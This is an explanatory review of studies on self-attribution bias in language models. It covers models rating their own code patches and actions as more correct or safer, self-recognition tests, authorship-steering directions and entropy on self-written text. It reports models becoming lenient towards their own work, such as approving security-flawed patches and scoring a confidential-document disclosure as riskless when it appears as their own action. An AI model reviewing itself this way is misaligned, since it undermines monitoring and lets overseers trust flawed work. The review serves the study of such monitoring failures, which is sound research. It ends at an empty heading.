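A good rater gives passing patches higher ratings than failing ones. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well a rater does this. It is the probability that a randomly chosen passing patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen failing one, with ties counting as half. Random guessing gives 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

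GPT-5 rated its own patches with an AUROC of 0.99 in a fresh context, 0.92 when the patch was in the previous turn, and 0.89 when it wrote and rated the patch in the same turn. It therefore ranked about 1 in 100 pairs wrongly in a fresh context, compared with 8 and 11 in 100 in the other two formats.

Equal leniency towards every patch wouldn't lower the AUROC. In an invented example, two passing patches are rated 9 and 8, and two failing ones 7 and 3. The AUROC is 1, and it stays at 1 if all four ratings rise by a point. If only the failing patches' ratings rise, by two points each, they become 9 and 5, and the AUROC drops to 0.625. Khullar and colleagues found that failing patches gained more than passing ones. The scale may explain part of this, because a patch already rated 9 can't gain much.

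An AUROC of 0.99 is very high for a model that judges patches by reading them. Khullar and colleagues posted a summary on the forum LessWrong, where a reader noticed that almost all the other models scored GPT-5's patches lower than those of the much smaller GPT-5 nano. The reader wondered whether the problems were too easy or the ratings too uninformative. The AUROC figures cover only GPT-5's patches, so the ratings may be less accurate for other models' work.

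The bias also affected decisions. In one setting, it made a model five times as likely to approve a patch with a security flaw. In the email simulation, Claude Opus 4 sometimes gave the disclosure of a confidential document a risk score of 9 or 10 out of 10 in a fresh context, but 0 when the disclosure appeared as its own action. Such extreme reversals were uncommon, but they favoured the model's own action five to ten times as often as they went against it.

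An earlier version of the study, *Language Models Rate Their Own Actions As Safer* (2025), gives averages for 65 high-risk computer-use scenarios. The mean risk rating fell from 82 to 61 out of 100 when the action was in the model's previous turn, and by 15.6 points when the model rated the action in the same turn. Rating an action in the same turn therefore isn't always worse than rating it one turn later, although it was for GPT-5's patches.

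Khullar and colleagues varied how much Claude Sonnet 4 could reason in the code-risk task and found no consistent change in the bias. Longer reasoning did weaken it in some cases. They suspect this happened because the software removes the reasoning afterwards, which leaves the action in a context less like the one that produced it. In Tsui's correction experiments, by contrast, reasoning almost removed the self-correction blind spot. The results may differ because a model can solve a maths problem again and compare the answers, but a risk rating has no answer to recompute.

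### Whether the rater wrote the patch

When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches in the self-attributing formats, the AUROC stayed at 0.99. This comparison changes both the rater and its relation to the author, so Sonnet 4 might simply be less prone to the bias. According to the study, same-turn results for other models' work were also left out, so it is unclear where one of these figures came from.

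Khullar and colleagues provide better evidence from a larger comparison. They had models rate patches written by every model in the group and measured how much each rating changed between the fresh context and the previous turn. The bias was strongest when the rater had written the patch, and it often disappeared when another model had written it. The pattern was similar for correctness, security risk and short stories about ethical dilemmas.

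To isolate the effect of authorship, let b(R, A) be the rise in rater R's ratings of author A's patches when they move from a fresh context to the assistant's turn. For two models, 1 and 2, the authorship effect is

[b(1, 1) + b(2, 2)] / 2 − [b(1, 2) + b(2, 1)] / 2

Suppose the two models raise their ratings of their own patches by 2.0 and 1.0 points, and of each other's by 0.6 and 0.4 (also invented). The average increase is 1.5 points for their own patches and 0.5 for each other's, so the authorship effect is 1.0 point and the other 0.5 comes from the position alone. The subtraction removes the effect of a rater that is lenient towards everything in the assistant's turn, and of an author whose patches make every rater lenient there. A LessWrong commenter proposed the same kind of averaging for the ratings themselves.

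In reply, Khullar and colleagues pointed out that models showed little leniency towards their own patches in a fresh context. A general preference for their own style therefore can't explain the result. The bias seems to appear only when the model generated the text itself and the text is in the assistant's turn.

Self-directed consistency predicts this extra rise for the model's own patches, but the simplest form of speaker-level consistency doesn't. This comparison is therefore among the strongest evidence for self-directed consistency. However, a model might also identify speakers by style, as Ye and colleagues found, and treat an unfamiliar patch as someone else's work even when it's labeled as the assistant's. The extra rise could then come from the model keeping each speaker consistent, using its own style to identify the assistant.

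The paper is also not entirely clear about what the raters saw. The main text describes placing other models' patches in the assistant's turn, and the printed prompt for that format names no author. But the appendix says that in the same cross-model experiments, the rater was told that a different model had generated the output. If so, the stated author changed along with the true author, and the comparison can't separate their effects.

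### The chosen option and the displayed option

A model may also rate something more highly just because it already appears in the model's turn, as Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found for multiple-choice answers. Khullar and colleagues therefore included a control to separate this anchoring from a preference for the model's own choice.

The model first rates every option from 0 to 10, then picks one and rates them all again. The researchers also display options that the model didn't choose. If the ratings of all displayed options rise equally, anchoring is enough to explain the rise. If the chosen option's rating rises more, the model favours its own choice.

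The study found that models favoured the option they had selected. In the earlier version, models rating their chosen answer in the same turn raised its correctness rating in 65.0% of cases and lowered it in 29.9%. On ethics questions, they rated their choice as less harmful than before in 70.4% of cases and more harmful in 21.9%. When the choice was in the previous turn, the split was much closer, at 48.0% and 40.8%. These percentages cover only the chosen option, so they don't show how much of the rise is due to anchoring.

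A model's rating of an option can also rise after the model chooses it because a second evaluation found that option better. If a model first gives two options a 6 and then finds on re-evaluation that one is better, it will pick that option and rate it higher, even if the act of choosing has no effect on the rating. A set of 1,000 questions with no valid answer helps test this explanation, because re-evaluation can't reveal that any option is correct. Models still became highly confident in their answers after choosing, which suggests that making the choice itself raised the ratings.

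### Actions that the rater didn't take

In the computer-use scenarios, the models hadn't generated the actions they rated, so position alone was enough to shift the ratings, as speaker-level consistency would predict. For code risk and ethical stories, Khullar and colleagues also saw the bias in some models when the work was by other authors. True authorship strengthens the effect in coding, but the effect doesn't generally require it.

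Two features of the computer-use test may have affected the size of the shift. The researchers left out cases where a model refused to accept that it had taken the harmful action or replaced it with a safer one. The models might have rated the action as high-risk in those cases, so leaving them out could make the average shift look larger. Also, in the fresh context the model rated an action it might take, while in the other formats it rated one it had already taken. An action already taken may seem safer if it has caused no visible damage yet.

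The results for essays are harder to interpret. In a ranking of the ten models by average shift in harmfulness rating, three have positive values, up to 0.74 points, and seven have negative values, down to −2.42 for Gemma 3 27B. According to the caption, positive values indicate more self-attribution bias, which would mean that most models judged essays more harshly when the essays appeared to be their own. But the earlier version reports that models rated these essays as less harmful in 48.4% of same-turn cases and more harmful in 26.6%, with an even larger difference in the previous-turn format. The two results would be more consistent if the negative values were drops in the harmfulness rating, in which case the caption reverses the meaning of the signs.

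The context that produced an action may also contain good reasons for it. An assistant might forward a document because an earlier message authorised it to. A reviewer who sees only the forwarded document would not know this, so the assistant's lower risk rating would be correct. *Language Models Rate Their Own Actions As Safer* states that the computer-use prompts gave the model the same information in both conditions, but equal information is harder to guarantee for a long task.

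For code correctness, useful information in the context can't be the main explanation for the bias, because information about the bug should have helped GPT-5 tell passing patches from failing ones, but its ratings became less accurate. The context might still mislead the model. A patch can look sensible to a model that has just followed the steps leading to it, and a model may find its own steps easier to follow than another model's. Another LessWrong commenter asked how much of the bias comes from seeing these steps and how much from reading the same content twice. Repetition alone wouldn't explain why the model's ratings rise more for its own patches than for patches by others.

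Khullar and colleagues used short, simple prompts and didn't test long agent sessions. The bias could be stronger or weaker in such sessions, because they contain more of the work behind an action, but software may shorten or summarise that work.

### When a sentence names the author

In a fresh context, the researchers asked models to rate patches with security flaws. They told the model that it had written the patch, that another model had, or nothing about the author. A model's average ratings under these three conditions typically stayed within half a point of each other on the ten-point scale. Ratings changed much more when the patch was placed in the model's own previous turn.

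This seems to conflict with Kumaran and colleagues' finding that telling Gemma another model had given the first answer removed its tendency to stick with that answer. However, the text was in different places in the two experiments.

| Where the text was | Stated author | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| User's message | The rater or another model | Similar ratings (Khullar and colleagues) |
| Assistant's turn | None | More favourable ratings (Khullar and colleagues) |
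| Assistant's turn | The model itself | Fewer changed answers (Kumaran and colleagues) |
| Assistant's turn, apparently | Another model | No fewer changed answers (Kumaran and colleagues) |

A statement about who wrote a text may cancel the attribution that comes from the text's position in the conversation but be unable to create that attribution on its own. The studies also used different material, since a rater can inspect a patch but not the reasons behind a single letter. The warning that the other model's accuracy was unknown may also have affected Gemma. Neither study placed a patch in the assistant's turn and said that another model had written it. That test would show whether a statement can cancel the bias in ratings.

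Later work shows that telling a model who wrote a text can affect its rating even when the text is not in the assistant's turn. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, tested ten newer models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. Each model picked sets of 20 story elements from the same pool of 200 ready-made sentences, then the models rated the sets for qualities such as originality and coherence. Because the sentences were ready-made, writing style could not reveal which model had picked a set.

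The prompt described each set as "your own selection" or as coming from "another language model", and half of these labels were false. Labelling a set as the model's own raised the average score by 0.43 points on a scale from 1 to 7, regardless of which model had picked it. Who had actually picked the set made a difference of only 0.02 points, which wasn't significant. All ten models gave higher scores to sets labelled as their own. Compared with their scores for unlabelled sets, six models rated sets labelled as their own higher and sets labelled as another model's lower. Claude Opus 4.7 showed only the increase, and GPT-5.5 showed only the decrease.

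The shift of 0.43 points on a scale from 1 to 7 is about 7% of the range, close to the effect that Khullar and colleagues considered small, which was half a point on a scale from 0 to 10, or 5%. The two studies' findings on how much a stated author changes ratings therefore differ less than their conclusions suggest. Chae and colleagues never placed a set in the assistant's turn, so their result for the true author doesn't contradict the coding results.

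Chae and colleagues repeated the test with research proposals that another model had rewritten in a uniform style. The self-label raised the overall score by only 0.196 points on a scale from 1 to 10. The label raised ratings for novelty and excitement but lowered the rating for feasibility by 0.116 points.

The stated author can have a much larger effect when the text is a bare opinion. In *Beyond Sycophancy*, Wang and Koch (2026) gave each of eight models moral dilemmas along with a position it hadn't favoured. The prompt presented this position as an earlier answer from the model itself, the user or another AI. GPT-4o then preferred the planted position to its original one in 91% of trials when the position was presented as its own, 44% when it was presented as the user's and 17% when it was presented as another AI's. In the five models that the study counts as newer, the gap between the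 "own answer" and "another AI" conditions was only 5 to 27 percentage points, with GPT-5.4 at the low end.

Much of the effect came from the word "your". GPT-4o adopted the position in 80.6% of trials when the prompt began "Note that your previous answer was", but in 13.3% when the prompt omitted "your". The word "your" alone was enough to sway Qwen-3.7-Max, while GPT-5.4 hardly reacted to either wording. Once a model had adopted the position, the claimed source no longer mattered. When GPT-4o read an argument for its original view, it kept the planted position about 24% of the time, regardless of the source named in the prompt.

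These results fit the idea that the source matters most when there is little else to judge. They also show that, at least in older models, falsely attributing a view to a model can be enough to make it adopt that view, which is compatible with speaker-level consistency.

Telling a model that it was responsible for a failure can also change how it explains the failure. *Taming Actor-Observer Asymmetry in Agents via Dialectical Alignment* (2026) used invented incidents with no clear cause. Models tended to blame outside causes when they played the agent that had failed, and to blame the agent when they reviewed the incident as observers. This tendency was strongest in smaller models, but GPT-5.1 attributed 94% of the failures to the agent whichever role it played. The models hadn't actually caused any of these failures, so the result is about the effect of an assigned role, not of true authorship.

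*Same Text, Different Filename* (2026) gives judge models identical texts under filenames that suggest different authors. In a pilot, a judge scored texts 0.239 points lower when the filename named a language model than when it named a person. This shows a general bias against text labelled as AI-written. The pilot doesn't test whether a judge favours its own model family, because its judge came from none of the three families whose names the main experiment uses.

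### Testing a model that reviews its own work

Developers often test a reviewer on a fixed set of patches, many written by other models or people. Khullar and colleagues' coding results suggest that such a test can make self-review look more reliable than it is. Suppose a developer approves patches rated 7 or higher because other models' failing patches rarely score that well. If the reviewer adds two points to the scores of its own failing patches, it will approve ones that would otherwise have scored 5 or 6. To catch this, the developer has to test the reviewer on work it has just produced, in the same format the finished system will use.

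Khullar and colleagues recommend moving the action and the relevant transcript to a fresh context before asking for a rating. Since the bias came mainly from the action's position in the conversation, a fresh context should remove most of it even when the same model does the rating. A follow-up question in the same conversation takes less computation, because the software can reuse cached results.

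The evidence is less clear on whether a fresh context helps a model find more errors. In *Cross-Context Review*, Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed 30 pieces of code, documentation and presentation scripts containing 150 planted errors. The study scored each review by F1, which combines the share of errors found with the share of reported problems that were real. Reviews in a fresh session scored 28.6% and single reviews in the original session scored 27.1%, a difference that wasn't significant. A second review in the original session scored 21.7%, significantly worse than a review in a fresh session. However, those two conditions also differed in the language of the review.

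The records behind these figures are weak. The updated version of the study drops one of the three runs for single reviews in the original session, because most of that run's findings appeared word for word in the script that wrote the result files. With that run included, the fresh session would have done significantly better than a single review in the original session. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) uses the same 150 errors and adds reviewers from other companies, but its records for Claude's own reviews also lack the original model output.

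Both studies planted errors that the reviewer hadn't made. If self-attribution bias is strongest for text that a model generated itself, these studies may underestimate how much a fresh session helps with a model's own mistakes. But Tsui's results suggest that a fresh session may remove the leniency without making those mistakes much easier to find.

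## Whether models can pick out their own text

In Khullar and colleagues' coding experiments, models were most lenient towards patches they had written themselves that appeared in the assistant's turn. The most direct way to check whether a model recognises its own text is to show it the text outside the conversation it came from and ask about it. This tests explicit self-recognition, in which the model identifies its own text, rather than implicit self-recognition, which shows up only in measurable behaviour.

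Researchers use two tests to measure whether a model can recognize its own text. In the paired test, the model is given two texts that answer the same request and has to pick the one it wrote. In the single-text test, it is given one text and has to label it as its own or not. Random guessing is right 50% of the time in the paired test. The single-text test is harder to score because the result depends on how many of the texts are the model's own.

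Suppose ten models each write 100 texts, and one of the ten then judges all 1,000. The table shows three hypothetical sets of answers.

| Answers | Own texts claimed | Others' texts claimed | Plain accuracy | Average of accuracy on own and others' texts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always "no" | 0 of 100 | 0 of 900 | 90% | 50% |
| Always "yes" | 100 of 100 | 900 of 900 | 10% | 50% |
| Some real ability | 60 of 100 | 270 of 900 | 69% | 65% |

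The model that always answers "no" gets the highest plain accuracy, although it can't tell its own texts from others'. Giving the two kinds of text equal weight corrects this.

### Models that rarely claim a text

In *Know Thyself?* (Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025), ten models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, wrote stories, explanations and opinion pieces, then judged the whole collection. When asked whether they had written a single text, their average accuracy was 82.1% for texts of about 100 words and 72.3% for texts of about 500 words. Both figures are lower than a model would get by always answering "no". Most of the models did answer "no" nearly every time. In one case, GPT-5 reasoned that claiming authorship without certainty wasn't a good idea. GLM-4.5, by contrast, claimed almost half of all the texts.

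Bai and colleagues conclude that models consistently fail to recognise themselves. Scoring below 90% doesn't prove this, because the model in the table's last row also scores below 90%. Their F1 scores combine the share of texts a model labelled as its own that really were with the share of its own texts that it labelled correctly. No model reached 30%, but the model in the last row would score only 28%, so a model with a modest ability to recognise its own text could also score this low. Better evidence for their conclusion is that the models with higher F1 scores labelled many texts as their own regardless of who wrote them.

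In a second task, the models picked each text's author from a list of all ten models. They were right just over 10% of the time, about what guessing would give. At least 94% of their answers named a GPT or Claude model, although those models had written only 40% of the texts. Some models wrote out reasoning that often linked good writing to GPT, Claude and Gemini, so assumptions about quality seem to have driven many of the choices. The task also requires a model to recognize its own name, and GPT-5 dismissed "gpt-5" as not real on the grounds that it hadn't been released yet.

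Frontier models have since become much better at naming a text's source. For *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) collected stories, news articles and op-eds by 34 models from 11 labs. Without a list of candidates, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon named the right lab for 98% of the texts by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models. Their accuracy was at most 35% for the other eight labs, and models usually mistook texts by Moonshot's Kimi K3 for Claude's.

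Desai and colleagues didn't ask the models whether they had written the texts themselves. But a model that can attribute texts this accurately could answer that question from its general knowledge of how each lab's models write. Because it identifies competitors' texts too, it wouldn't need any special access to its own authorship.

### Claiming the better answer

In *Self-Recognition in Language Models*, Davidson, Surkov and colleagues (2024) had ten models each write "security questions" whose answers should help the model distinguish itself from others. All ten then answered the questions without being told their purpose, and each tried to pick out its own answer from a set of two, three or five. The researchers removed answers that named a model or its developer.

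Some models did better than chance on average at recognizing their own text, while others did much worse. Given two answers, Claude 3 Opus picked its own over GPT-3.5's about 88% of the time, but GPT-3.5 picked its own over Claude 3 Opus's only about 30% of the time. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time, so GPT-3.5 must have used some cue that led it to the wrong answer.

That cue was probably the quality of the answers. The models largely agreed on which models' answers to claim as their own, and their choices followed a similar pattern when they were asked which answer they preferred. This shared ranking was much weaker when the two answers came from different questions, which makes their quality harder to compare. A strong model that always claims the better answer will appear to recognise its own text, because its own answer is usually the better one.

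Verbal habits such as preambles and refusals also helped models pick out their own answers. With answers of up to 100 words, Claude 3 Opus identified its own 82% of the time when they began with a preamble and 62% of the time when they had neither a preamble nor a refusal. Llama 3 70B reached 88% on answers that contained a refusal and 67% on answers with neither. The lower figures are still above chance, but a preference for the better answer could also explain them.

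### Telling assistant text from human text

The best-known positive result comes from *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct* (Ackerman and Panickssery, 2024). They gave Llama3-8b-Instruct summaries and continuations of existing texts, written by itself, by people or by other models. When shown texts in pairs, the model could tell its own from human ones in all four datasets, and from other models' texts in three.

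Llama was using length as a cue, since its texts were often longer than the others. After the researchers trimmed all texts to the same length, it could barely distinguish its own from those of other chat models, but it could still distinguish its own from human texts. The base model failed the paired test. When lengths differed, it took the longer text to be someone else's, though the longer text was usually its own. The chat model used length correctly, which suggests that it had learned something about its own outputs in post-training.

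The next table shows the single-text results against human writers. The score is the share of pairs in which the model gave "Yes" a higher probability after its own text than after the human one. A model that always answered "no" could therefore still score well if it gave "Yes" a slightly higher probability after its own texts.

| Kind of text | Chat model | Base model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| News highlights (CNN and Daily Mail) | 57.2% | 50.0% |
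| One-sentence BBC news summaries | 61.0% | 50.3% |
| Summaries of Wikipedia articles | 52.3% | 49.5% |
| Continuations of documents and forum posts | 65.8% | 48.5% |

The chat model's result for Wikipedia summaries isn't significantly different from chance. The other three are, but they are modest.

The model could have identified its own text more accurately by using perplexity, since the median perplexity of its own continuations was about a ninth that of the human ones. But its answers correlated only weakly with perplexity, with coefficients of at most 0.16.

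A model doesn't need much self-knowledge to tell its own text from human text, because it could claim whatever sounds like an AI assistant. Many current models are very good at spotting such text. Desai and colleagues found that Gemini 4 Carbon detected 97% of fully AI-generated texts and wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human texts. Even so, *AwarenessBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses a paired test against human text as one of its measures of self-awareness. People scored 100% on this test in a pilot, which suggests that the two kinds of text are easy to tell apart.

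### A direction that controls the claim

Ackerman and Panickssery also looked for the basis of these answers in the chat model's activations. They calculated a direction in much the same way as Tsui, but used pairs of texts, one by the model and one by a human, that the model had judged correctly. Adding this direction to the activations in the middle layers made the model claim to have written almost any text, and subtracting it made the model deny having written almost any text. For example, the unmodified model guessed that a journalist had written a news report about election lawsuits, but with the direction added it answered "I think that I wrote this!"

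Adding the direction had no effect on an unrelated yes/no task, so it doesn't simply make the model agree. Removing the direction cut the rate of authorship claims from about 50% to under 30%. The researchers could also change the model's choice in the paired test by adding the direction only while the model read one of the texts.

The direction controls whether the model labels a text as its own, correctly or not. Cheerful, conversational texts activated it most, while unpleasant or highly technical ones pushed activations the opposite way. Because post-training encourages cheerful, conversational writing and discourages the other kind, the direction seems to reflect an assistant-like tone more than information about who wrote the text. Activations along this direction were higher for self-written texts than for others in both the base and chat models, but they correlated with the model's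 answers only in the chat model, and the correlation was weak.

A model's activations can contain more information about a text's source than its answers reveal. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Surgery*, tested three models with about 8 billion parameters, whose average accuracy in the single-text test was between 39% and 49%. The researchers collected final-layer activations for texts by the model and by others, and found the main directions in each group. For a new text with activations h, they calculated

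E_own = ‖V_ownᵀ h‖ and E_other = ‖V_otherᵀ h‖

where the columns of each matrix V are the main directions of one group. If E_own was larger, they attributed the text to the model. They then edited the activations so that the model gave the corresponding answer. Accuracy rose to 83.3% for Qwen3-8B, 66.2% for Llama-3.1-8B and 88.0% for a DeepSeek model.

This method uses a calculation outside the model to make the decision. The improvement shows that the activations contain useful information, but the model hasn't learned to recognise itself. The information needn't be about the self, because trained classifiers can identify a text's source model with high accuracy, as *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) notes.

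Ardoin, Schäfer and Wunder (2026), in *LLM Self-Recognition*, found an even clearer separation with a simple classifier. The classifier distinguished four small models' own news summaries from human ones with an AUROC of at least 0.98, whether or not the model could see the original article. Perplexity worked almost as well with the article, but no better than chance without it. How predictable a text is to a model therefore depends heavily on whether the model can still see the request that produced it. The comparison summaries were all written by people, so the classifier may have detected AI writing in general rather than each model's own.

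### What remains when the writers are equally good

In *Self-Generated Text Recognition*, St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues (2026) examined how much test design affects the results. They gave 21 models both the paired and the single-text test, using summaries, chat replies, answers to sensitive questions and code. The texts appeared either in a user's message or in earlier assistant turns. In the single-text test, the researchers told the models that half of the texts were their own, and weighted own and others' texts equally in the score, so a model that always gave the same answer would score 50%. They also asked each question twice, swapping the order of the texts or the meaning of the answer options.

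As a measure of quality, they used Elo scores from Arena, a site where people vote on which of two models gave the better reply. A model with a lead of 100 points should win about 64% of such votes. The researchers then fitted a line to the results:

accuracy = α + β × (rater's Elo − writer's Elo)

Here α is the rater's expected accuracy when the other writer has the same Elo score, and the slope β measures the effect of the gap in capability. Within a given test, α varies by rater but β does not. The assistant-turn figures below come from a smaller group of models than the user-message figures.

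| Test | Where the texts were | Average accuracy at equal Elo | Change per 100 Elo points | Raters above 50% at equal Elo |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Paired | User's message | 59.9% | 15 points | 21 of 23 |
| Paired | Assistant turns | 59.8% | 9 points | 12 of 12 |
| Single text | User's message | 54.0% | 6 points | 19 of 23 |
| Single text | Assistant turn | 51.6% | 5 points | 8 of 12 |

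In the paired test with a user's message, an average rater should pick its own text 75% of the time against a writer 100 points weaker and 45% of the time against one 100 points stronger. This reproduces the pattern Davidson and colleagues found. The effect of the other writer's ability looks smaller in the single-text test partly because half of the score comes from the model's own texts, where that ability makes no difference.

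The Elo gap explained 23% to 34% of the variation in a rater's accuracy. In the paired test, models that often picked their own text as the one they had written also tended to pick it as the better one (R² between 0.61 and 0.89, depending on the kind of text).

Most raters still beat chance at equal Elo. In the paired test with a user's message, Claude Opus 4.1 reached 72% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 75%. St. Amand and colleagues conclude that quality accounts for only part of recognition. The rest could come from recognising a style, or from differences that Elo doesn't capture. Two models with the same Elo score can differ in how well they write code or summaries, and the researchers didn't control for length or correctness. A model might also rate its own texts higher than human voters do, and claim them for that reason.

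The lowest figure in the table, 51.6%, is the most relevant to the rating experiments, in which a single patch appeared in the assistant's turn. If models respond to true authorship in that setting, as the coding results suggest, they may do so without being able to reliably identify the text as their own. The two studies used partly different models and tasks, so this comparison is rough.

### Training a model to claim a style

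St. Amand and colleagues also fine-tuned three open models to recognise their own text. The improvement usually carried over to other test formats, though less reliably to other kinds of text. After training in the other formats, Qwen3 30B's accuracy in the paired test with a user's message rose by an average of 56 percentage points, while GPT-OSS 20B's rose by only 2. Qwen3 30B's accuracy must have started at 44% or lower, which means it had picked the wrong text as its own more often than not. Training may therefore have taught it to reverse its choice more than to notice new differences.

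Other kinds of training can damage a model's ability to recognize its own text. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that models' performance in the paired test fell to chance after fine-tuning on data that makes them broadly misbehave.

Recognition training also affected how models judged quality. St. Amand and colleagues had the fine-tuned models rank replies to 805 instructions, including replies from their own original versions. After training on the paired test with chat replies, GPT-OSS 20B ranked its own replies 0.76 places higher on average, and Qwen3 30B ranked its own 0.45 places higher. Llama 3.1 8B ranked its own replies lower in five of seven training conditions. The researchers didn't measure whether the rankings became less accurate.

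The researchers then trained GPT-OSS 20B to label Qwen3 30B's texts as its own. It then ranked Qwen's replies 1.14 places higher than before. Its preference followed the style it had learned to label as its own, regardless of the true author.

### One model writing as many characters

In *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, G. (2026) had a single model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, write one-sentence news summaries as 22 personas, including a librarian, a pirate and a dragon. Each persona, and the ordinary Assistant, then judged whether it had written each summary.

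The Assistant claimed authorship of its own summaries with a probability of 0.85 to 0.88, and of human-written or famous texts with a probability near zero. But it claimed the base model's summaries about as confidently as its own. A claim therefore seems to mean that the Assistant could have written the text, whether or not it did.

The same model had written all the persona summaries, so a judge that tracked the true author would have claimed all of them. Instead, the Assistant claimed the librarian's summaries with probability 0.89 and the pirate's with probability 0.05. No judge claimed a persona's summaries more strongly than that persona did. The claims weren't always mutual, since the pirate claimed the dragon's summaries with probability 0.97 but the dragon claimed the pirate's with probability 0.30.

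G. used entropy to explain these differences. The Assistant was less likely to claim a summary if its entropy while reading it was much higher than that of the persona that had written it (r = −0.81). For the more distinctive personas, the best predictor was a comparison with the Assistant:

entropy advantage = H_Assistant(text) − H_persona(text)

In an invented example, a model's entropy on a text averages 2.0 nats per token when it plays the Assistant and 1.4 when it plays a pirate. The pirate has an advantage of 0.6 nats, so the model should tend to claim the text when playing the pirate. The comparison worked less well when most other personas took the Assistant's place. G. suggests that the model weighs two possible authors, the character it is playing and the Assistant. This is only a partial explanation, because predictions for personas left out of the analysis had a correlation of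 0.47 with the actual claims. Low entropy alone isn't enough for the model to claim a text, since it predicted famous texts very easily but still denied writing them.

These results fit speaker-level consistency, since each character tends to claim what that character would have written. But a model told to be a pirate may take the question to be about the pirate, so it may still know which texts it actually wrote. A sharper test would ask a model to judge another model's close imitation of its style. Claude could be tested on Kimi K3's texts, which models often mistake for Claude's. If Claude claimed them as readily as its own, it would be recognising a style that the two models share.

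## What happens inside a model when it reads its own words

A model may react to its own text even when it can't identify the author. G. and Lindsey looked for such a reaction without asking the model anything, by measuring its entropy, or uncertainty about the next token. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct had a median entropy of 0.02 nats on its own replies and 1.74 nats on web pages. Replies and web pages differ in much more than authorship, so the main experiment compared answers to the same questions.

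### Five models reading each other's answers

Five post-trained models with 27 to 72 billion parameters answered 20 questions, such as how vaccines work. Llama, one of the five, then read all the answers in the assistant's turn, in the user's turn and without role labels. Its entropy, a measure of uncertainty, was lowest on its own answers in all three formats. The assistant label lowered its entropy further and widened the gap between its own answers and the others'.

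G. and Lindsey tested whether Llama's answers were simply easier to predict by having all five models read one another's answers in the assistant's turn. Each model was least uncertain when reading its own answers, so no one model's answers were easiest for all five. The pattern also held when all five wrote and read as pirates, or as scientists. When Llama alone switched between characters, its entropy was lowest when the writing and reading characters matched, and lowest of all when both were the ordinary Assistant.

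Llama's base model had nearly the same entropy when reading the same answers, whoever had written them. But it hadn't written any of them itself, because the Llama answers came from the post-trained version. OLMo-3 32B, an open model with a published checkpoint for each stage of training, gives better evidence about post-training because each checkpoint read its own answers as well as those of other models.

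| Latest training stage | Assistant's turn | User's turn or no labels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Next-word prediction only (base model) | Almost no gap | Almost no gap |
| Supervised fine-tuning (imitating example replies) | Less uncertain on own text | More uncertain on own text |
| Preference training (favouring the better of two replies) | Less uncertain on own text | Less uncertain on own text |
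| Reinforcement learning (rewarding correct answers) | Gap grows a little | Gap grows more |

The model doesn't need to have written the text used in supervised fine-tuning or preference training, so it can develop this reaction to its own output without ever being trained on it. G. and Lindsey suggest that training only on the assistant's replies may make a model more confident in the assistant's turn, and that this confidence then reinforces itself.

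The gap also grew with model size. It was absent in models with about 2 billion parameters and reached 0.1 to 0.4 nats in models with about 70 billion. A drop of 0.4 nats is equivalent to choosing among a third fewer equally likely words. Each size group contained only two or three models, and the groups included partly different model families, so size may not explain the whole trend.

### How a surprising word changes the next prediction

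To see how text changes a model's entropy, G. and Lindsey took a fixed context, added one token and measured the entropy again. They repeated this with likely and unlikely tokens. Let H be the entropy before the token, ΔH the change after it, and S the token's surprise, which is the negative logarithm of its probability. The results roughly followed a straight line:

ΔH / H ≈ a(S − H) / H + b

The difference S − H is how much more surprising the token was than the model predicted on average. The slope a measures how much the relative change in entropy varies with this difference, and the intercept b is the relative change after a token that is exactly as surprising as predicted.

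The next table uses invented values, with H = 1 nat and a = 0.2. For the 5% token, S is 3.0, so the first term is 0.2 × (3.0 − 1) / 1 = 0.4. If b is zero, entropy rises by 40%.

| Probability of the added token | Surprise S | New entropy if b = 0 | New entropy if b = −0.3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 0.1 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| 37% | 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| 5% | 3.0 | 1.40 | 1.10 |

The slope was similar for the post-trained Llama in a chat and for both the post-trained and base models reading web text. The intercept was near zero for both models on web text but strongly negative in the chat. In a chat, the post-trained Llama therefore becomes more certain even after a token that is no less surprising than expected.

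When a model samples its own text, S equals H on average, so the first term averages to zero, leaving only b. If b were −0.3 at every step, five steps would cut the entropy to 17% of its starting value. Real replies can't keep narrowing like this, because new choices keep arising. The chat measurements were also taken at the start of replies, where one word can determine much of what follows, such as whether the reply is a list or a definition. Some of the negative intercept may therefore be due to position.

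Steering supported the idea that surprise affects entropy. G. and Lindsey averaged Llama's activations after tokens with different levels of surprise, then steered the model towards one of these averages. Steering towards the high-surprise average raised the entropy of the next prediction, and steering towards the low-surprise average lowered it. The model also represents its own entropy, but steering along that representation had almost no effect on the actual entropy. In chats, steering across a range of 0.93 nats changed it by only 0.04 nats.

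### Recognition or a feedback loop

Predictable text could produce much of this effect even if the model doesn't recognise the text as its own. A model's own text is easy for it to predict, which makes it more certain of what comes next, so the text it then writes is even more predictable. Llama's base model has this feedback loop too. Its entropy fell as the text went on when sampling favoured likely tokens more strongly than usual, and rose when sampling was more random than usual.

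The loop should work for any predictable text, whoever wrote it, including the famous passages that Llama disowned in G.'s experiment.

Some effects may be specific to a model's own text. With the chat format held fixed, Llama represented entropy and surprise along nearly perpendicular directions depending on whether the assistant's turns contained its own text or text from Qwen-2.5-3B. Qwen-2.5-3B is a far smaller model, so a difference in text quality might explain part of this.

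The main question is whether a model treats text it predicts well as text it wrote. Comparing texts that the model predicts equally well would help answer this. If Llama were more certain after its own answers than after Qwen answers that it predicted equally well, the feedback loop couldn't be the full explanation.

Lower entropy also doesn't show that a model agrees with the text, since the model can be almost certain that the next word is "Actually", such as one that starts a correction. These experiments found that authorship affects how post-trained models process text, and self-directed consistency requires this effect. They didn't measure whether the models stood by the claims in the text.

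### Comparing a reply with what the model was set to say

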